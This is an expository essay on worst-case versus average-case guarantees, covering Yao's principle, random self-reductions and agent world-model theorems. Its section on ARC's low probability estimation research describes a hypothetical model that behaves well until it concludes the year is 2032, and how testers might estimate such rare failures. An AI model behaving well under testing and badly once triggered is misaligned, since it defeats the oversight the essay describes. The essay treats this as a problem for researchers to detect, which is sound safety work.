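An adversary who knows which algorithm is running can make it fail every time. But if an agent picks one of the three uniformly at random after the adversary has chosen the instance, it succeeds with probability 2/3 whichever instance it faces. No other mixture has a better worst case. Each algorithm averages 2/3 over the three instances, so every mixture does too, and no mixture can exceed 2/3 on all of them. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give success probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4.

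The adversary can also choose the instance at random. If he makes all three equally likely, no algorithm succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, even if its designer knows the probabilities. Other distributions let some algorithm succeed more often. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, Algorithm 3 succeeds 90% of the time.

The designer can therefore guarantee 2/3, and the adversary can hold her to 2/3. In 1977 Andrew Yao proved that these two values are equal for any finite set of deterministic algorithms and any finite set of instances. If R is a probability distribution over the algorithms, which makes it a randomised agent, then

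max over R, min over x, of Pr over a from R [ a solves x ] = min over D, max over a, of Pr over x from D [ a solves x ].

The left side is the highest worst-case success that any randomised agent can achieve. The right side is the average success of the best deterministic algorithm under the hardest distribution. The left side cannot be larger, because an agent's success on its worst instance is at most its average success under any distribution D. That average is a weighted mean of the average successes of the deterministic algorithms the agent chooses among, so the best of them does at least as well under D. The reverse inequality follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

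Theorists mostly use the easy half, to show what randomised agents cannot do. Suppose a prize is in one of 300 boxes and an agent may open k of them. If each box is equally likely to hold the prize, a deterministic agent finds it with probability at most k/300, because it opens the same boxes in the same order until it succeeds. So no randomised agent can guarantee a success probability above k/300 on every instance. To guarantee two-thirds, an agent must be allowed to open at least 200 boxes, and 200 is enough if it chooses them at random.

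Conversely, suppose that for every distribution D, some deterministic algorithm, which may depend on D, solves an instance drawn from D with probability at least two-thirds. Then a single randomised agent solves every instance with probability at least two-thirds. In the example, no single deterministic algorithm reaches two-thirds under every distribution, because each fails completely when the adversary always picks the instance it fails on.

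Success under one distribution, or even a large class of them, does not guarantee success on every instance. In Impagliazzo's Heuristica, NP problems are easy on average only under samplable distributions, and the hardest distribution need not be samplable. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that showing NP problems are easy on average under every distribution would amount to proving P = NP.

Even when the premise holds, the theorem does not provide a method for building the agent. A designer could find the best R by solving a system of linear inequalities, with one inequality for each instance and one unknown for each algorithm. For instances of 100 bits, the system would have 2¹⁰⁰ inequalities, or about 10³⁰.

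The agent could be much smaller. Suppose we draw k algorithms independently from the best R and use an equal mixture of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the mixture's success probability on a given instance is more than 0.05 below R's is at most exp(−0.005k). With 2¹⁰⁰ instances, the expected number of such shortfalls is below 1 once k exceeds 13,863. So there is a list of about 14,000 algorithms whose equal mixture is at most five percentage points below R on every 100-bit instance. If the algorithms are fast, so is an agent that picks one at random from the list, but it may be that nobody knows how to write the list, and each input length may need a new one.

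### Correcting a program's mistakes with random inputs

For some problems, a program that is right on most inputs under a single distribution can be used to get the right answer on any input. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to do this in 1990, using a technique known as self-correction.

Take the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with arithmetic that wraps round at 101, and a linear function f, which means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Program P gives the right value of f on all but a share ε of the inputs. To find f(x), pick r uniformly at random and calculate

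P(x + r) − P(r).

If both values are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). The number r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, because adding x moves every number the same distance round the circle. Each call to P is therefore wrong with probability ε, so at least one is wrong with probability at most 2ε. This gives ρ(x) ≥ 1 − 2ε for every x, including those on which P itself always fails. If ε is at most 1/6, the corrected program meets the two-thirds threshold on every instance.

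For example, let f(x) = 7x, and suppose that P is wrong on the 16 inputs from 0 to 15, just under one-sixth of all inputs. P always gives a wrong value for f(5). With r = 40, the corrected program computes P(45) − P(40) = 12 − 78 = −66, which is 35 modulo 101, the correct value. The program can go wrong for only 21 of the 101 values of r, so ρ(5) is at least 79%, compared with the 68% guaranteed by the general bound.

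Since f(x) has only one right value, a majority vote over repeated runs raises the success probability further. At ε = 1/6, 47 repetitions bring the error below 1%, using 94 calls to P. At ε = 1%, three repetitions bring it to about 0.1%. The random choices must be fresh, because an adversary who could predict r would choose x so that P fails on x + r.

Self-correction also makes tests on random inputs much more informative. If ε were above 1/6, P would match trusted answers on 26 out of 26 random inputs less than 1% of the time. For a function known to be linear, 26 successful tests are therefore good evidence that the corrected program meets the two-thirds threshold on every input.

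The method is a random self-reduction, which converts any instance x into several random instances and combines their answers into the answer for x. Each random instance, taken alone, has the same distribution whatever x is.

### From linear functions to the permanent

Random self-reductions also exist for much harder problems, such as computing the permanent of a square matrix. To compute the permanent, one multiplies together one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and adds up these products over all possible choices. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Nobody knows a fast way to compute permanents of large matrices exactly, and a fast method that worked on all of them would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

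Suppose that P computes the permanent of most n × n matrices modulo a prime larger than n + 1. To find the permanent of a particular matrix X:

1. Draw a matrix R with random entries.
2. Use P to compute the permanents of X + R, X + 2R and so on up to X + (n + 1)R. Each of these matrices is uniformly random, whatever X is.
3. The permanent of X + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, because it is a sum of products of n entries. Its n + 1 known values determine the polynomial, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of X.

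For a 2 × 2 matrix, the value at zero is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. With the matrix above, a random R with rows (5, 1) and (2, 7), and arithmetic modulo 101, the three values are 81, 24 and 41. The formula gives 243 − 72 + 41 = 212, which is 10 modulo 101, the correct value.

All n + 1 calls must succeed, so the method guarantees a success probability of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. For 100 × 100 matrices, this is at least two-thirds if P fails on at most one random matrix in 303. Later methods tolerate a constant share of errors by using more values than the polynomial needs and correcting the wrong ones. Most theorists doubt that a fast algorithm can compute every permanent, so they also expect every fast program to fail on a noticeable share of random matrices.

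### Why the method does not extend to NP-complete problems

Nobody has found a similar reduction for an NP-complete problem, such as deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. Bogdanov and Trevisan report a 1993 result by Feigenbaum and Fortnow that helps explain why. Under standard assumptions, no random self-reduction for an NP-complete problem can fix all its queries in advance and give each a distribution that does not depend on the input. The reductions for linear functions and permanents both have this form.

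The proof shows that such a reduction would make it easy to verify that a formula has no satisfying assignment. A sceptic could run the reduction many times and ask an untrusted expert to answer its random queries. The expert must support every yes with an assignment, which the sceptic can check, so he can cheat only by answering no when the answer is yes. But the queries always have the same distribution, so the sceptic can know beforehand roughly what share of the answers should be yes. If the expert cheats often, too few of his answers will be yes, and if he cheats rarely, most runs of the reduction will still be correct. Theorists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has such a short verification, because this would contradict a widely believed generalisation of P ≠ NP.

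Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result in 2003 to reductions whose queries may have any distribution. Their version still applies only to reductions that fix their queries in advance and work with any average-case solver. A reduction might avoid both results by using earlier answers to choose later queries, or by using the solver's code.

The results rule out certain proofs, but hard NP problems may still be hard on average. Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, because secure encryption is possible only if some problems have random instances that are easy to generate but hard to solve. A proof that P ≠ NP would not establish average-case hardness unless someone also showed that it follows from worst-case hardness.

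Reducing the share of instances on which a program fails is easier than eliminating failures entirely. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a result by O'Donnell about reducing that share. Roughly speaking, if fast programs could solve every NP problem with an error rate slightly below one-half (about 40% on instances of 1,000 bits), other fast programs could solve them with an error rate of only 1/q(n) on instances of n bits, for any polynomial q.

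Shuichi Hirahara has since found arguments that avoid the obstacles by using the fact that the average-case solver is itself a fast program. In 2018 he gave such an argument for the problem of estimating the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within a time limit. In 2021 he proved that if every NP problem is easy on average in Levin's sense, then every problem in the class UP has an algorithm that solves all its instances in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. UP contains the problems whose yes-instances each have exactly one short proof.

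At n = 1,000, with a hidden constant of 1, this is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ needed to try every possible proof of that length. The result links average-case and worst-case difficulty, but the bound is far from polynomial and covers only UP, so Heuristica remains possible.

### When the distribution can change only so much

A random self-reduction ensures that the solver receives only instances distributed according to D, the distribution it can handle. Without one, a user can still bound the failure probability if D dominates the distribution in use, meaning that no instance is more than M times as likely in use as under D. If a run fails with probability F on an instance drawn from D, then it fails with probability at most M × F in use.

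Levin's theory uses the same inequality to compare problems. Suppose a fast translation turns instances of one problem into instances of another, and each instance of the second problem is at most polynomially more likely to come out of the translation than to be drawn from that problem's own distribution. Bad instances that are rare under that distribution are then also rare among the translated instances, so an algorithm that works on average for the second problem also works on average for the first.

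Using the bound requires many test runs when M is large. Suppose a user wants to show, by testing on instances from D, that the failure probability after the change is at most 1%. If N independent runs all succeed, the 95% upper limit on F is about 3/N.

| Largest increase in likelihood, M | Failure probability needed under D | Runs without a failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
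| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

An adversary can put all the probability on a single instance x, which is in effect what people did when they trained opponents to beat particular Go programs. The increase is then M = 1/D(x), and the bound guarantees a two-thirds success probability on x only if F is at most D(x)/3. If D picks 20 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, every instance has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, and no realistic value of F is small enough. The bound can protect against a moderate change of distribution, but in practice it seldom guarantees success on every instance.

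### Failure probabilities too small to sample

Sampling cannot measure the smallest probabilities in the table with a practical number of samples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, is looking for other ways to estimate them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this task low probability estimation. Given a model, a formally specified distribution D and a yes-or-no property of the model's output, the goal is to estimate the probability that the output has this property. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) said the main reason to study tiny probabilities is that they can become much larger when the distribution changes.

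He imagined a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could try to trigger the bad behaviour with forged newspaper articles, but the model might notice inconsistencies in them. They could randomise details such as the president's name, so that a very small share of the articles would be convincing. An estimator that found a small but positive probability of bad behaviour would then reveal the problem, even if nobody had found an article that triggered the behaviour.

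An audience member asked why the probability under an ordinary distribution should represent what happens under an adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train the model on them, also depends on someone thinking of plausible situations, though he was not sure that this was a good answer. Under the M-fold bound, an estimate of 10⁻¹² is reassuring if M is a million, but not if real articles from 2032 are a trillion times likelier in use than under D.

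Estimators can do better than sampling by using the model's structure. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities roughly, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. But multiplying the probabilities is only valid because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

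### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on language models with one, two and four layers. As Hilton described the experiments, the inputs were independently drawn tokens, and the rare event was that the model gave its highest score to a particular token, such as "tree". Each estimator could use as much compute as about 100,000 runs of the model, and the events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about a billion runs.

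The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so ρ(x) was 0 or 1 and all the randomness came from the inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, studies the complementary case, in which a model's own random choices occasionally produce a harmful answer. If one run on a fixed prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer, a billion runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

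The most successful methods in Wu and Hilton's tests used importance sampling, which draws inputs from another distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if the event occurs once in 100 draws from the new distribution, and the inputs that cause it are on average 100,000 times more likely there than under D, the estimate is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷. Importance sampling still requires finding inputs that cause the event.

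Quadratic logit decomposition, a method closer to ARC's approach, splits the model's internal state at the last layer into two parts and combines each first part with every second part, so that 1,000 runs yield a million artificial states. It then counts how many of these would produce the rare token. The method treats the two parts as independent, although the calculation only ensures that they are uncorrelated. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. A reply to the online question *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* calls this a negative result for ARC's agenda, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, importance sampling, but adds that first experiments are not conclusive.

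The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability q and an estimate p equals

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. This suits a user who relies on the M-fold bound, since underestimating F makes the limit on failures after the change too low. But the loss is infinite if the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. They also report that importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and therefore returns zero.

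Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise an underestimate than an overestimate. They also introduce an estimator that approaches a rare event in stages. It takes a collection of internal states, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with variations on the ones it kept, and repeats. If one-tenth of the states pass at each of eight stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁸.

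When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat the strongest baseline on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition could do better when underestimates are penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. The new method is also biased, because it draws states from a fitted approximation to the model's true distribution of states.

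### Random networks and what remains unproved

ARC's clearest success so far concerns much simpler networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, which alternately multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and apply a simple function to each result. Both the weights and the inputs were random. Their algorithm starts with the means, correlations and higher-order statistics (called cumulants) of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes them, without running any input through the network.

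For networks of width n and a fixed number of layers, the algorithm provably takes on the order of n/ε² steps to reach a mean squared error of ε², whereas sampling takes n²/ε². The proof assumes that the function applied at each layer is a polynomial and that ε² is at most of order 1/n². In experiments at width 256 with a more common function, the algorithm's error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

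The researchers also tested the new algorithm on rare events, with a computing budget equal to 5,695 samples. For an event of probability p, N samples give a typical relative error of about 1/√(Np), so sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once p falls below 1/N. The new algorithm had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about one in 570,000. It beat every other method tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

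The theorem is itself an average-case guarantee, with networks as the instances. It limits the error averaged over random weights but allows large errors on a few unusual networks, and trained networks are unusual by design. Wu and colleagues list trained and adversarially chosen networks among the open problems, and suggest that an estimator may need a record of how the weights were trained or selected. Even for random weights, they do not know whether any such method can match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small.

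ARC conjectures that the approach works much more generally. According to its matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of the network's list of weights, from which an estimator can deduce average outputs as accurately as sampling does in the same time. If there were only one question, the explanation could simply state the answer, so the principle requires accuracy on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. It does not guarantee accuracy on a question chosen by an adversary. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the last set of weights was trained.

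Proving the principle would not by itself solve the problem of rare failures. The principle requires a mean squared error no larger than that of N samples, which for an event of probability p is p(1 − p)/N. An estimator that always answered zero would have a squared error of p², which meets this limit whenever p is at most 1/(N + 1). The accuracy requirement is therefore weakest for the events that sampling misses. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have more structure to use, but this is a further conjecture.

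Any estimate also depends on a program that recognises catastrophic outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that researchers there do not yet know how to build one that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe but would almost never be triggered by a useful model.

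## Agents given goals: competence on every goal and competence on average

No agent can call a fair coin correctly with probability two-thirds, so a threshold of two-thirds would count even a perfect agent as incapable of this task. Many goals in an uncertain world are similar. For example, a delivery robot may depend on a road that floods half the time, however well it drives. One remedy is to compare an agent's success probability with the highest that any agent could achieve. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use such a relative threshold in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that any agent meeting it on a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

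### A threshold relative to the best agent

Their environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no rewards. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth is the length of the sequence. A goal may also allow alternatives. In the researchers' example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

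An instance x is now a goal together with a starting state. Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic agent, so the randomness in ρ(x) comes entirely from the environment. Let ρ*(x) be the highest success probability that any agent could achieve on x. The normalised regret is the share of this that the agent fails to obtain, 1 − ρ(x)/ρ*(x). An agent is competent to depth n if, on every goal of depth n or less,

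ρ(x) ≥ (1 − δ) ρ*(x).

Here δ is the largest regret allowed on any goal, not the share of instances that a two-level guarantee excludes.

Suppose the robot can attempt the repair, which would work 30% of the time, or search for an engineer, which would work 60% of the time, but not both. The best achievable probability of success is 0.6. A robot that always attempts the repair succeeds half as often, so its regret is 0.5. With δ = 1/3, a robot would have to succeed at least 40% of the time.

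With δ = 1/3, an agent must meet the familiar two-thirds threshold on a goal that the best agent always achieves, but needs a success rate of only one-third when calling a fair coin. If the best agent succeeds once in a million attempts, one success in 1.5 million is enough, so an agent can be competent in this sense and still fail nearly every time. A tester also has to know ρ*(x) to apply the standard, which usually means already knowing the transition probabilities.

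### Bets that reveal the transition probabilities

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with probability p = 0.3. The agent must press the button ten times, and it can succeed in either of two ways:

- It begins with action L, and the lamp lights on at most k of the ten presses.
- It begins with action R, and the lamp lights on more than k of them.

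The agent can always return to the button, so its best strategy is to pick the likelier side and then press the button ten times. Its first action is in effect a prediction of how often the lamp will light.

| k | Probability of at most k lights | Probability of more than k lights | Better opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | R |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | R |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | R |
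| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | L |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | L |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | L |

An optimal agent switches from R to L at k = 3. An observer can infer from its opening actions, without watching the lamp, that p is about 3/10. The informative bets are those near the switch, at k = 2 and k = 3, and even the best agent wins these less than two-thirds of the time. No agent could therefore meet an absolute threshold of two-thirds on the goals that the proof depends on.

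An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point. A deterministic agent that bets on the worse side wins only with that side's probability. With δ = 0.1, the agent must obtain at least 90% of the better side's probability. No wrong bet in the table achieves this, so the agent still switches at 3. With δ = 0.5, it needs only 50%, so it may bet wrongly at k = 2, where the worse side is 62% as likely as the better one, and at k = 3, where it is 54% as likely. The switch may then come at 2, 3 or 4, so the observer's estimate of p lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

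The theorem covers every transition in the environment. If a deterministic agent is competent to depth n > 1 with any δ below 1, an observer can estimate each transition probability p from its choices with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten presses correspond to a depth of 21, because each press adds two items to the sequence and the opening action adds one. When δ = 0.9, the agent need only obtain a tenth of the best achievable probability. If p = 0.3, the error is then at most 0.205 at depth 101 and 0.021 at depth 10,001. Even a poor agent reveals a great deal if it meets the standard on long goals. As the number of presses grows, most wrong bets become so unlikely to win that an agent making them would fail even a very lenient standard.

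Rare events are an exception. Whether the lamp lights with probability 0.001 or 0.005, it will more likely than not stay dark for a hundred presses. An optimal agent therefore makes the same bets on a hundred presses in both cases, and needs to distinguish them only for longer goals.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal on goals that concern only the next step, its choices are consistent with any value of a given transition probability. The proof uses the fact that if every action is equally likely to achieve the goal, such as lighting a lamp, then every action is optimal, however likely success is.

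### An experiment with agents that fail on some goals

A real agent might do well on most goals and fail completely on a few. Its worst regret is then 1, so the theorem gives no information about the agent. To test this case, Richens and colleagues built a random environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount.

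They used a simpler kind of bet, between a run of one outcome and a run of its opposite. If the probability p of light is 0.3, one light press is less likely than three dark presses in a row (0.343) but more likely than four (0.240). An agent that bets on the more likely option in both comparisons reveals that p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

Every agent had a regret of 1 on some goals, at every depth. Such failures can easily occur when goals involve long runs. Suppose that p is 0.5 but an agent estimates it at 0.48, and the agent must choose between 200 lights in a row and 210 dark presses in a row. It will bet on the dark presses, which are in fact 1,024 times less likely, so its regret exceeds 0.999. Yet even the best agent would achieve this goal with probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. A relative threshold gives such a goal the same weight as one that the best agent achieves every time.

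Despite these failures, the method recovered the transition probabilities fairly well from the bets. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with runs of up to 10 and 0.031 with runs of 200 or more. For agents trained on 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155. With 10,000 steps, an agent sees each combination of state and action about a hundred times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from a hundred observations gives an average error of about 0.03. The method therefore seems to have been about as accurate as the agents' data allowed.

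These agents, however, planned their actions with an explicit model that they had estimated from the training steps. The experiment is good evidence that an observer can extract a model from the choices of an agent that has one, even if the agent sometimes errs. It can't show that an agent needs a model to be competent on average, because every agent tested was built to use one.

### Agents that toss coins

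A deterministic agent has to commit itself to one side of each bet, whereas a randomised agent can hedge. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to choose its opening action and then pursues that side as well as possible. If the better side wins with probability F, the agent succeeds with probability

½F + ½(1 − F) = ½.

The agent always obtains at least half of F, the best achievable probability. Since F is at most 1, the agent's regret never exceeds 1/2 on any of these bets. But it behaves the same way whatever p is, so we can't infer anything about p from its choices.

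*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to randomised agents with δ below 1/2. An agent that picks the better side at most half the time succeeds with probability at most 1/2, which meets the standard only if (1 − δ)F ≤ 1/2. To meet the standard, the agent must therefore pick the better side more than half the time whenever F exceeds 1/(2(1 − δ)), which is 0.625 for δ = 0.2 and 0.98 for δ = 0.49. In the lamp example with δ = 0.2, this applies at every k except k = 2, where F is 0.617. An observer who knows how often the agent picks each side can still locate the switch to within one step.

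For bets on n presses, which have depth 2n + 1, the error in the estimate of p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

The logarithm is natural. The table gives L and the resulting limits for p = 0.3 and 1,000 presses, and the limit for a deterministic agent.

| δ | L | Largest error, randomised agent | Largest error, deterministic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
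| 0 | 0.69 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| 0.4 | 1.79 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| 0.499 | 6.22 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| 0.4999 | 8.52 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | infinite | no limit | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | undefined | no limit | 0.046 |

L grows slowly until δ is very close to 1/2. Each time the gap between δ and 1/2 shrinks tenfold, L rises by about 2.3. For the same accuracy, the observer needs roughly twelve times as many presses at δ = 0.4999 as at δ = 0. At δ = 1/2 the coin-tossing agent qualifies, and no number of presses will help. Cifuentes points out that this limit comes from a proof that relies on two-sided bets. The proof doesn't settle whether other goals could reveal something about an agent with a larger δ.

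He compares the result with primality testing, where the randomised Miller–Rabin test needs only well-known facts about remainders but the deterministic AKS test relies on deeper mathematics. Similarly, a randomised agent can mix two strategies instead of finding out exactly which is better.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of alternatives a goal needs. A bet on ten presses combines 1,024 patterns of light and dark, and each further press doubles the number. He proves that competence on goals with only two alternatives, such as the runs in the experiment, is enough to recover the transition probabilities of a deterministic agent's environment. The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

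His result for randomised agents still holds if the agent can't see the state it is in. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the button as often as it needs to, so it can achieve the best possible success probability as long as it places the right bet at the start. This works because the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes suggests that the theorem might fail if goals rewarded speed.

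### Average regret over a stated family of goals

Competence on every goal, like any worst-case guarantee, is hard to establish by sampling. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires only that regret be small on average over a specified family of goals. In the setting of Richens and colleagues, this family contains one bet for each transition and each value of k from 0 to n, with all bets equally likely. His results also cover randomised agents.

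A lemma connects regret with the share of wrong choices. Let the better side of a bet win with probability 1/2 + m and the worse side with probability 1/2 − m. If the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its normalised regret is

w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

When the better side wins with probability 2/3, m is 1/6 and the fraction equals 1/2. A regret of 0.1 then means the agent picks the wrong side 20% of the time. As a check, the agent wins with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, which is 90% of 2/3.

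| Better side wins with probability | Regret if the agent always picks the worse side | Share of wrong choices at a regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | cannot reach 0.1 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 55% |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

Regret says little about choices between nearly equal options, since even an agent that always picks the worse side of a 51–49 bet has a regret of only 0.04. Nayebi's proof therefore ignores the bets near the switch and uses the lemma on the rest. If the average regret is r, the error in the estimated transition probabilities, averaged over all transitions, is at most about

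1.41/√n + 2r,

plus a term of order 1/n. (This version counts a bet as near the switch if its better side wins with probability below 2/3. Other cut-offs give different constants.) With n = 10,000 and an average regret of 0.01, the average error is at most about 0.034.

This is weaker than the worst-case theorem because the term 2r does not shrink as goals get longer. Suppose an agent behaves as if the lamp lit with probability 0.35 when the true value is 0.3. For 1,000 presses, it bets on the wrong side for k from 300 to 349, and its average regret over all 1,001 values of k is only about 0.04. It can keep making this mistake no matter how many presses the goals involve. Under the standard of Richens and colleagues, the same agent fails badly, because at k = 349 it bets on a side that wins less than once in a thousand attempts. An average over transitions can also hide large errors on a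 few of them.

In return, the assumption is much closer to something a tester could check. With 20 states, five actions and n = 100, the family has 202,000 bets, and a random sample is enough to estimate the average regret, provided the tester can work out the best achievable probability for each sampled bet. A single disastrous bet hardly changes the result, whereas it would make the worst-case theorem useless.

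Nayebi applies the same lemma to memory. Suppose that two different histories end in the same observation, and that one side of a bet wins with probability 2/3 after the first history, while the other side wins with probability 2/3 after the second. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the histories must pick the first side with the same probability q after both. Its regret is (1 − q)/2 after the first history and q/2 after the second, so the average is 1/4 whatever q is. An agent with a lower average regret on these bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the histories.

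The conclusion covers only distinctions that the chosen goals test. If a sealed box contains a red ball with probability 0.6, the best even-odds bet is on red, and the same is true if the probability is 0.9. An agent that faces only even-odds bets can therefore be optimal without distinguishing the two cases. Nayebi proves that this can happen even when the family of goals includes an even-odds bet on every possible sequence of future observations. The family must also exclude bets that nearly always have the same answer. Otherwise, an agent could achieve low regret by always giving that answer, like the program that answers "no" whenever it is asked if a number is a perfect square.

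A tester can recover the missing information by setting harder goals. If the agent has to choose between a bet on red and a lottery that wins with a known probability λ, it should switch to the lottery when λ passes 0.6 in one case and 0.9 in the other. Nayebi proves that if a tester uses K evenly spaced values of λ and the average regret is r, the mean squared error of the inferred probabilities is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. With a single lottery at even odds, the bound rises to 0.5, which is no better than guessing one-half every time.

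### Robust performance and the structure of agents

These theorems show what information an agent must have, given how well it performs. The agent structure problem instead concerns how the agent works inside. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, credits Scott Garrabrant with a short statement of the problem, "Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?" In Altair's working idea, such an architecture has a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a representation of what the agent values.

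Altair defines good performance by imagining that a program runs in every environment of some class for a fixed number of steps and then gets a single overall score. He considers expected utility the most natural score. It is an average like Nayebi's, weighted by the probability assigned to each environment. He suspects that a weaker requirement might be enough, namely that the program tends to push its environment towards states that rank higher in some order.

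The class of environments has to be varied. If it contains only mazes without loops, a program that follows the left-hand wall solves all of them. The program would satisfy the strictest worst-case guarantee over that class but contains nothing like a planner or a model.

A harder case is a look-up table that lists, for each sequence of observations, the action a successful agent would take. The table performs exactly as well as that agent. It would also pass the test of Richens and colleagues, because an observer could work out the transition probabilities from its entries in the same way. They acknowledge that their theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

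Altair suggests two ways to exclude such tables. One is to limit the length of the program. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, so with two possible observations per step it has over a billion rows for sequences of 30 steps. A much shorter program with the same behaviour must use some pattern in that behaviour. The other way is to require robustness, which means that performance holds up as the class of environments grows. Eventually a situation arises for which a finite table has no row, and from then on the agent does no better than its default action.

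Altair wants a theorem that gives the least agent structure a program can have, given its length, running time and how far its score falls short of the ideal. He does not yet call this a conjecture because performance and structure lack exact definitions. He would be equally interested in a proof that some programs perform robustly without any such structure.

### Guarding against the worst environment in a set

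An expected score requires a probability for each environment, and an agent may have no good basis for choosing these. Infra-Bayesian decision theory therefore lets the agent use sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a hypothesis might give only a range, such as 0.2 to 0.4, for the probability that a lamp lights. The agent chooses the action whose lowest expected score across the set is highest. It is in effect playing against an adversary, as in Yao's principle, but this adversary can only choose distributions from the agent's set.

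Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B, which succeed with different probabilities in three environments.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Action B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

If only the first two environments are possible, an agent that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 will prefer A, because A's average success is 0.76 and B's is 0.6. An infra-Bayesian agent that considers both environments possible will prefer B, because B's worst case is 0.6 and A's is 0.2.

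Adding the third environment reverses this choice. Both actions have their lowest success rate there, 0.02 for A and 0.01 for B, so the infra-Bayesian agent picks A. It gives up a much better chance of success in the second environment for one extra success per hundred attempts in the third. The choice therefore depends heavily on which environments are in the set, and a single nearly hopeless one can determine it.

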